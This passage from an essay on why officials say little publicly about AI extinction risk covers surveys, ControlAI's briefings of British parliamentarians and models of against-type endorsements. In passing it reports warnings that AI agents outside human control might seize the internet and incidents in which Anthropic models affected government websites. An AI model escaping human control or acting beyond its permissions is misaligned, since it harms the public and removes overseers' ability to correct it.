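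Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" group after anxious calls and messages from communications staff. Only one Democrat objected to being called "positive". The one Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from "mixed" to "very positive". So some Democrats were uncomfortable with a label that summed up what they had already said in public. They may have thought the label inaccurate, since few members oppose AI outright. Being critical of AI is also much broader than fearing extinction, and most of these Democrats may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

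### What surveys of officials have found

Surveys can give a better idea of how common a worry is, though researchers have mostly asked officials about milder dangers than extinction. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Of these, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Given two views to choose from, 73 percent agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while the rest thought the risks would not be too hard to address. Republicans (70 percent) were almost as likely as Democrats (76 percent) to be concerned. The parties differed more over the remedy, as 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation.

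Those answers predate ChatGPT, and the response rate was about 2 percent, so the legislators who replied were probably unusually interested in AI. Still, the answers suggest that in 2021 Republicans did not have to hide concern about AI in general.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass* surveyed congressional staff before Congress renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's authority in 2024. Sixty-three percent said the member they worked for thought it important to prioritize legislation on the risks of AI (71 percent of Democratic staff and 55 percent of Republican staff), but only 13 percent expected Congress to pass any AI regulation that year. This gap does not necessarily show that members hide their worries, because most bills fail whatever members think of them. Only 20 percent of the same staff expected a law on rail safety, a cause members can support openly.

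YouGov polled British members of Parliament in 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* describes a later YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs, in which 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. British politicians will evidently admit that they are uneasy about such content and that they don't understand the technology.

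*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) found only about 20 members of Congress whose public statements seemed to take AGI seriously. The author had Anthropic's model Claude search for public statements on AI by every member and had a second model score them. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members. The author checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy.

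Comparing those 20 members with Punchbowl's 63 percent would exaggerate how much Congress hides. A member who worries only about deepfakes would count toward the 63 percent but not the 20, even if that member hid nothing. To measure hidden fear of catastrophe, someone would have to ask the same officials about it both privately and on the record.

### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

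ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, came closer to doing this than any pollster. Its staff briefed British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction and then asked them to take a public position. The numbers come from two accounts by Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, and a third by the forum user lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to Torchbearer Community. Some ControlAI staff founded that group, and it collaborates with ControlAI. The third account acknowledges this conflict of interest and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

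*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes a campaign that started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez emailed parliamentarians she did not know to offer a 45-minute briefing, and kept writing to those who did not answer. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

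Between 80 and 85 percent of the officials were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had mostly just used a chatbot now and then for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the debate about AI's dangers. Both groups welcomed a chance to ask what they called "silly questions".

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asked the parliamentarian to support a four-sentence statement. It first cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then contrasts specialized AI, which helps growth and public services, with superintelligent AI, which would compromise national and global security. It ends with a call for the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

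When ControlAI showed the draft to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes thought they were right. Yet one in three of the lawmakers she met by May 2025 signed.

García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, divides the growth in supporters into stages. Recruiting the first 10 or so was slowest, because there were no colleagues' names to show and signing seemed riskier. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, each new signature took less work. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents wrote to their MPs using ControlAI's email tool. Some parliamentarians with no earlier contact with the campaign joined after hearing others speak.

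The published counts are as follows. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, gave the March figures, and the July figure is from a Fortune column, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

| Date | Briefings in the UK | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | Not given | 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
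| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 | Not given | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | Not given separately | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 | Andrea |
| May 5, 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5 percent | lgonza |
| July 30, 2026 | Not given | Over 125 | Not given | Ahmed |

Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 were from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. The Westminster group was split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons. About three full-time staff did the work over sixteen months from December 2024, according to lgonza and the co-author. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024.

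### Which signatures fit ignorance and which fit permission

The early briefings mostly suggest that lawmakers were unaware of the risks rather than silent about them. According to Andrea, ControlAI often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risks from superintelligence and who left the meeting as supporters. Those lawmakers had no earlier worry to hide, and they signed because the briefing persuaded them.

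The slow start fits a lack of permission better than ignorance. The first parliamentarians heard much the same case as later ones, but they had no colleagues to point to. If ignorance were the only obstacle, the rate of signing should have stayed about the same. By a rough calculation, it rose. One in three of the first 70 would be about 23 signatures. If all 160 meetings reported by May 2026 were first briefings, a rate of 48.5 percent would mean about 78 signatures in total. The other 90 meetings would then have produced 55 of them, a rate of about 61 percent.

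But other things changed too. García Martínez kept improving her pitch. Sexualized deepfakes became a political scandal, and AI became more visible in everyday life. Supporters presumably introduced her to the colleagues they thought most likely to agree. Some of the first 70 may also have signed months later, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

Signatures that did not result from a briefing are stronger evidence for permission. The 48.5 percent figure excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. If briefings account for about 78 of the 125 signatures, about 47 came about some other way. Constituents' emails directly produced only five to ten of those, by lgonza's estimate. That leaves around 40 parliamentarians whose signatures came from neither, and many of them had probably seen colleagues sign first. Colleagues can pass on information as well as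 reassurance, so even these signatures are not evidence of permission alone.

Members of the House of Lords never face voters, so if fear of voters was holding parliamentarians back, peers should have signed more readily than MPs. They did, but only slightly. Peers made up 35 percent of the sample García Martínez describes and MPs 42 percent, yet the two houses supplied almost equal numbers of signatures. Luciana Berger, a peer and former Labour MP, now leads the campaign in public. But peers may also have more time to read about AI, and the difference between the houses is small enough to be chance.

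The staffers who thought "extinction" would put everyone off misjudged Parliament, even though they worked there. Their mistake looks like the pluralistic ignorance in the smoke experiment, where each person took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. It also suggests that some parliamentarians overestimated the risk of signing.

The statement's wording probably made it easier to sign. Signatories only have to say that eminent people have called the risk of extinction a priority, not that they expect extinction themselves. Labour members could also say that they were holding their own government to its promise. The 125 parliamentarians who signed may therefore not all fear extinction.

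Fewer politicians were willing to take a more exposed position. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI's campaign with the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union that began in March 2011 and won the support of 87 MPs in about a year. MPs already knew about the European Union, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI, which had neither advantage, took longer to get about half as many MPs. This is what one would expect if ignorance of the issue and the lack of a prominent early signatory both slow a campaign down, though the comparison can't show which matters more.

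The acceleration may not have lasted. Supporters passed 110 by March 2026 and reached 125 in early May, but Fortune still reported "more than 125" at the end of July. The columnist may have used an old figure, or the campaign may have been running out of parliamentarians who were willing to sign once others had, since colleagues' signatures would not persuade members who never agreed.

About half of those briefed did not sign. Ignorance or lack of time does not explain this well, because they had heard the case and signing takes a minute. Some must have disagreed, others must have been nervous, and ministers could hardly sign a criticism of their own government. García Martínez does not say how many were in each group. She warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor an idea is stupid, which makes disagreement easy to mistake for timidity.

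### Officials who have heard the case and disagree

Some of the objections García Martínez heard were sincere disagreements, from people who had no hidden worry to voice. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

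Policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a metaphor nobody should take literally, according to an article in TIME. Fewer can think so now, but taking AGI seriously doesn't have to lead to fear of extinction. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously, and classes seven of them as worried mainly or only about losing a race with China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison". These members accept that very powerful AI may arrive soon and conclude that America should build it first.

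Vice President J.D. Vance has publicly weighed the worry about losing control of AI against a worry about China that he thought might be greater. Soares recalls that an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on racing, while Soares was glad to see him engage with the problem.

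Republicans who want little regulation also seem to say so openly. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans in Mathur's database were generally positive about AI. Tom McClintock of California told her, "The less government is involved in this, the better." A permission structure for supporting AI safety rules would have no effect on McClintock unless he privately disagrees with that statement, and nothing suggests that he does.

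Among officials who speak about AI risk, those who know more about the technology seem to worry more. Three of the members of Congress most worried about safety, all Democrats, have technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia is studying for a master's in machine learning. Perhaps understanding the technology makes people worry, in which case others are quiet because they know less about it. But technical credentials also protect a politician from looking foolish, so these three may need less permission to voice their worries.

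### Too little time and too few staff

Akash Wasil's meetings in Washington are the best evidence for the explanation that officials are too busy. In May and June 2023, while working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, mostly junior policy aides. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue in which hath, another forum user, asks the questions.

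Wasil had expected staffers to laugh at the idea of AI causing extinction, but they didn't. They usually said that AI was very important but that they had a hundred other priorities. Many seemed worried but had no plans to work on the problem and did not expect their member to. They were glad somebody else was thinking about it. About one office in ten was considering legislation. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help.

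These staffers were willing to tell a stranger they were worried, so embarrassment was not their main difficulty. They treated the danger as somebody else's job, much as bystanders assume someone else has called for help. With 535 members in Congress, each office could reasonably think its effort would make little difference. An endorsement would not change that reasoning, though an assignment from their member might.

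Staffers may also have been less worried than they sounded. Wasil usually mentioned loss of control as one of several dangers, so a staffer who nodded may have been thinking about cyberattacks. He knew that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave more weight to actions such as introducing him to colleagues or asking for help with a draft. A commenter on Akash and hath's post wrote that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

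Staff in both countries have too much to do. British MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. In Washington, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the AI newsletter Transformer that he gets visits from staffers whose only instruction is that the boss "wants to do something on AI" (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, June 2026). A member who wants to do something but has nobody to plan it will look, from outside, just like one who is waiting for cover. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, saying they could go home very aware of it and still not know how to act.

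By 2026, few American officials had never used AI. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), six in ten policymakers used it at least once a day, and Republicans used it more than Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Republican aide who used a chatbot to write amendments to spending bills, and whose subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and draft questions for them. The 80 to 85 percent figure from Britain in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to Washington now. But officials can use a chatbot every day without hearing why anyone thinks future AI systems might be uncontrollable.

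Congress could also hire people to explain AI. Its Office of Technology Assessment produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes but does not seem to want to. A modern replacement might cost about $100 million a year, a tiny part of federal spending. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. The shortage thus exists partly because members would rather go without advice on AI than be blamed for spending money on themselves.

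## Endorsements and whose word counts

An official with three aides and no technical adviser will often judge a warning about AI by who gives it. This is a reasonable shortcut, because few politicians can check a claim about what future systems will do, but most know who tends to say what and who profits from saying it. They should pay special attention to an against-type endorsement, meaning support from someone whose interests or loyalties suggest they would be opposed.

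### What a surprising warning tells a listener

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, used a model of a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advice to challenge the common assumption that a neutral adviser is best. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to foreign policy. Myers argued that when an adviser recommends against a kind of policy they normally favor, the leader learns that the policy may do real harm, which is information a neutral adviser could not have provided.

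Suppose a habitual critic of technology companies warns of catastrophe with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. An ally of the industry warns with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how far a warning should move a listener. It is 1.5 for the critic and 5 for the ally.

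An official who initially sees a 10 percent chance of real danger has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by each warning's ratio gives 1.5 to 9 after the critic's warning and 5 to 9 after the ally's. Silence from either one is also evidence, since each might have spoken.

| Adviser | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Official's belief after a warning | Official's belief after silence |
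|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual critic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Industry ally | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36 percent | 6 percent |

The ally keeps quiet about half of all real dangers but rarely raises a false alarm, so the official should take the ally's warning more seriously.

An official who will back a bill only if the chance of danger is above 20 percent has no reason to listen to the critic, because nothing the critic says can change that decision. A second official, who will back the bill unless the chance falls below 5 percent, would be swayed by the critic's silence but not by the ally's. Each official gets more from the adviser who shares their leaning. Calvert concluded that a rational person will sometimes seek out sources on their own side, which is usually taken for closed-mindedness. A pro-industry senator who listens mainly to people in the industry may be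 behaving sensibly, but then hardly anyone else can change the senator's mind.

A second endorsement adds less if it depends on the first. Two allies who reach the same view separately would bring the first official to 74 percent, but if one is only repeating the other, the official should stay at 36 percent. Long lists of signatories from one small field fall somewhere in between.

A distrusted source can move listeners' beliefs in the opposite direction from its message. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies a model of rational voters in which negative information about a candidate can strengthen the opinion of people who already liked the candidate. Warnings can backfire in the same way. If an official thinks an activist group warns with probability 0.4 when a danger is real and 0.5 when it is not, the likelihood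 ratio is 0.8, and a warning from the group lowers the probability the official assigns to the danger from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

### Protection needs an audience

An endorsement can also give an official permission or cover, even if it contains no information, as long as it is visible to the people whose reaction the official fears. For example, if an industry ally phones a senator to say the danger is real, the senator is informed but not protected. The protection comes when the ally repeats this on television, because the senator then has somebody to point to.

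The person best able to inform an official about AI may be unable to protect that official politically. A chip engineer whom no voter has heard of might be an excellent source but provide no political cover. Support from a popular football coach who knows nothing about AI could make a senator's position look normal at home. An endorsement can also protect an official without being surprising. A Republican who expects to be called a traitor for backing AI rules is safer when other Republicans back them, even if everyone expected those Republicans to do so.

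### Experiments on vaccines and climate change

An endorsement that works by giving information should persuade people in every party, while one that works by giving permission should persuade mainly the endorser's own side. An experiment on climate change fits the informational account. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, had people read a statement denying climate change, followed by a correction saying that scientists broadly agree humans are causing it. They randomly attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan climate scientists. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, 1,341 people took part, and the correction worked best when it came from Republicans, whatever the reader's own party. Permission cannot explain this result among Democrats, who needed none to accept the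 science.

Benegal and Scruggs think Republican messengers were persuasive because they risked something by speaking up. In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science* (2018), they give the example of Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on the climate. The same risk makes such messengers rare. A Republican who would be persuasive on AI for this reason has a lot to lose, and would probably prefer that someone else speak out first.

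Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits the idea of permission better. Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the vaccine from Republican politicians, one from Democrats, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0 percent higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7 percent higher than the neutral group. Statistically, the effect was mediated by how much participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, which is a belief about their own side rather than about medicine. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement also said they were less likely to encourage others to get vaccinated.

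*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some watched a video of Donald Trump endorsing the vaccine, and others watched a video of an expert giving facts. Those who watched Trump were 85 percent more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated.

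Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted actual vaccinations because saying yes in a survey is easier than getting vaccinated. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on YouTube ads made from Fox News clips in which Trump recommended the vaccine. They showed the ads in randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates and reached about 6 million viewers. The treated counties recorded an average of 103 extra vaccinations each, or about 104,000 across all 1,014 counties, at roughly a dollar per extra vaccination.

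That would be very cheap, but the result could easily be due to chance. The one-tailed p-value was 0.097, and a more conventional two-tailed test would roughly double it. When Larsen and colleagues measured vaccination rates and weighted counties by population, the effect was no longer significant even at the 10 percent level. They also acknowledge that the advertisement may have worked because it was well made, and that one without a politician might have done as well.

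The ads seemed to work better in counties where Trump had won less than about 69 percent of the vote. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced the most pressure not to get vaccinated. That autumn, crowds at Trump's own events booed when he recommended the shot. If this explanation is right, even a party's leader can't give permission once its supporters have made up their minds.

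*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on endorsements, from ten experiments with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, telling people that Trump endorsed a future vaccine reduced the share who said they would take it by about 9 percentage points. Strong Republicans became more willing and Democrats less. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points without dividing the parties. In spring 2021, among people still unvaccinated, endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered the share by about 10 and 11 points respectively, and not only among Republicans. Facts about the virus and the vaccine sometimes had no effect, but when they worked, they moved people in both parties by similar amounts.

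The 2020 result doesn't contradict Calvert, because Trump was running for reelection and wanted a vaccine quickly, so people expected his endorsement. The 2021 results are harder to reconcile with Calvert. A vaccine endorsement from Trump was more surprising by then, yet none of the eight endorsements tested, including his, clearly helped on average. The average effect may not be what matters to an official, though. A Republican who fears a primary needs permission from Republicans and can live with annoying Democrats, but the same endorsement may defeat a bill that needs votes from both parties.

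Timing probably matters as well. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, which surveyed unvaccinated people in April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially good at persuading conservatives. It noted that studies from the summer of 2020, before political argument had hardened opinions, had found a clearer effect. Opinions on AI may be hardening in the same way. Jacobson and colleagues attributed early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established partisan cues. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats still had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them.

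These experiments tested voters, not officials. Officials have usually been briefed on what an endorser thinks, so they may learn less from the endorsement. But voters could keep their survey answers and vaccinations private, while officials take positions in public, so permission could matter more to officials than the experiments suggest.

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether people's support for AI regulation changes when someone expected to oppose it endorses it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested AI only as a messenger, and found that hints that a chatbot was biased against a person's party made it worse at correcting that person's misconceptions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) studied officials and found that Republicans supported AI regulation less than Democrats did, but it did not test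 endorsements.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known endorsement in the AI debate, a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month so he could speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, also signed. The Center said it wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm also creates common knowledge of danger.

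The company heads were the unexpected signatories, because people who sell a product rarely compare it to nuclear war. Hinton had less commercial interest in AI and had given up a job. Most of the signatories worked in the same field and knew one another's arguments, so their 350 names counted for far less than 350 independent opinions. The names still made it difficult to claim that only cranks worried about extinction.

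Political leaders quoted the sentence within months. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September while proposing an international panel of experts on AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech on October 26, shortly before hosting an AI safety summit. He added that people should not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He also announced an AI safety institute and said the government would not rush to regulate.

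Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats, so he probably learned little from the statement. It gave him cover to use the word "extinction" in public, because he could attribute it to hundreds of experts. ControlAI later opened its own statement for British parliamentarians with a similar attribution. The original statement was easy to quote partly because it called for no particular law, so officials could repeat it without promising anything.

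### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Unlike the earlier warning, which required little of them, a prohibition would have stopped their main project.

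The list was unusual for its mix of people. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Other signers included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

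Most of these signatures provide little information about AI. Bannon presumably knows no more about neural networks than the average senator. His signature is useful to a Republican who wants to oppose superintelligence without sounding like a Democrat, and Rice's is useful to a Democrat who wants to sound serious about national security. Mullen comes closest to being a surprising signatory, since one might expect a former military commander to worry more about falling behind China.

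Opponents can also use a mixed list against an official who cites it, for example by asking a Republican who cites Bannon about Rice. Baxter-King and colleagues tested a similar pairing by telling people that Trump and Fauci both endorsed the vaccine. Trump's name no longer divided the parties or put people off on average, but Fauci's name also lost its positive effect. The 2025 statement may have made the position safer to hold without making many officials want to hold it. The best-known politicians and officials on the list had also left office, so voters could not punish them at the next election.

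### The former officials who endorsed a book

Soares and Yudkowsky had sought this kind of protection a few months earlier for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Soares's account for MIRI, they approached only about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* lists endorsers with national security experience. Jon Wolfsthal, a former special assistant to the president for national security affairs, found the case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity "compelling". Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy had worked on the White House National Security Council, and Emma Sky had advised the commander of American forces in Iraq. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, went less far, saying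 the issue demanded attention.

The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. His background made him the least expected supporter of the six, and he is probably the most useful to a hesitant official. A senator can cite him to call for precautions while doubting that AI could wipe out humanity, a claim the senator would have to defend if citing Hill.

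Six favorable answers out of seven is less impressive than it sounds, because Soares does not explain how he and Yudkowsky chose the seven, and people tend to approach those who might say yes. Former officials also risk less than serving ones, so their support is weaker evidence. Still, one of Soares's friends, who had helped draft a California AI bill and favored a more cautious message, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what could be said in Washington.

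Members of Congress had praised the book only in private before it was published, but few of them could have seen the other endorsements by then, so their public silence doesn't show that the endorsements failed. The book has had some effect on people who hear its argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a discussion of it at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts nobody raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. These people chose to attend, so their responses are weak evidence of whether Hill's or Shanahan's name would move a senator.

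### Whether company chiefs warn in order to advertise

Critics say that AI executives are not against-type endorsers, because they profit from frightening people. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down their most advanced research. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at the time.

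The critics suspect several motives. An executive who calls a product dangerously powerful may please investors by advertising its power. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the left-leaning outlet Raw Story that he suspected "rent-seeking", meaning that large companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses asked him for regulation all the time because they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for future security products.

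Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, for instance in war. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

These critics are in effect saying that the ally raises more false alarms than people think. If company chiefs would warn with probability 0.4 even when there was no danger, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25, and their warning would raise an official's belief only from 10 to 12 percent. If they would warn just as often either way, their warning would not change the official's belief at all. A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely, so Cruz needs some other reason to think the risk is small.

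The companies' defenders can point out that some of the warnings predate the motive. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and Anthropic did support a California bill that imposed duties on the company. OpenAI cited its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Cruz could answer that large companies can afford rules and short pauses better than their smaller rivals.

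Scott objected more sharply that people with families should not be building something that will kill their families. Executives usually answer that others would build it anyway, less carefully. They may believe this, but it also gives them a reason to stay in business. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticized Amodei's essay from the other side, for not going far enough.

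The theory that warnings about AI are advertising is much less convincing when the warnings come from people who aren't AI executives. Hinton gave up his job at Google, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, and Hill and Shanahan do not sell AI. An official who distrusts the executives and ignores them still has to explain why these people are worried.

### When the messenger becomes a liability

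By October 2026, many people in Washington were tired of hearing from AI executives, sincere or not. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House advisers said the industry's leaders had become a serious political liability. Even officials who supported AI wished the executives would stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had already written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing" comments and an alarmist approach ahead of the share sale.

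Democrats disliked the executives for other reasons. Ro Khanna of California said nobody could trust billionaires to keep the public safe, and Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted his party to make an issue of the industry's political money. Anthropic had also annoyed the administration by attending a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. It told officials about them on October 8, and one official said, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

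An executive's warning about AI can inform officials but also make it riskier for them to agree publicly, even if they believe it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the president led the opposition to the executives' calls for oversight, so a Republican who repeats what Amodei says contradicts the president. A Democrat who repeats it may seem to be doing a billionaire's bidding.

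*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how top Democrats demanded new restrictions in November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading laboratories. They relied on what journalists had learned about the companies instead of what the companies chose to announce. Worries that employees raise internally are harder to dismiss as advertising, and a politician who cites them is attacking the companies rather than siding with them.

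Officials who stop listening to executives lose their best-informed source. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser who knows less or a biased one who knows more. If the bias is large enough, the leader is better off with the loyal adviser. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency that already evaluates some companies' models, could fill the loyal adviser's role. Its staff have no shares to sell, and they work for a president who calls the danger a hoax, so a public warning from them would go sharply against what people expect from someone in their position.

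## Signals from one's own party and from the other

Politicians can also endorse positions that people don't expect from them. A nervous colleague may value their support more than an engineer's, because the attacks would otherwise come from other politicians. Visible support from members of both main parties, called a bipartisan signal, can provide both permission and cover, and it suggests that neither party will use the issue against the other at the next election.

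Support from the other party alone can do harm, as Obama found when Republicans did not want voters to see them helping him. The official in the worked example values speaking at 4 and sees a 0.4 chance of an attack, which would do 20 units of harm. If only Democrats join, shared blame might cut the harm to 12, but appearing to betray the party might raise the chance of an attack to 0.5. Speaking is then worth 4 − 6 = −2. If several Republicans also join and the chance falls to 0.2, speaking is worth 4 − 2.4 = 1.6.

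A Republican who sponsors a bill with Democrats can still be attacked for it. A primary challenger who never sponsored the bill can present the Democratic names on it as proof of betrayal. A truce between the parties also doesn't bind outside groups with money to spend. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two new groups that would target AI skeptics in the midterm elections.

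### Why only Nixon could go to China

Some politicians don't need a partner from the other party because their own record protects them. Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism and then, in the early 1970s, opened relations with communist China. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models why a policy can be more credible when it comes from the politician least inclined to it. In the model, politicians in office know more than voters about the state of the world, but voters can't tell whether a proposal reflects that knowledge or the politician's ideology unless the proposal goes against that ideology.

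An earlier draft, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), includes a version simple enough to work through by hand. The example below uses invented numbers and replaces the draft's market reforms and peace treaties with AI rules.

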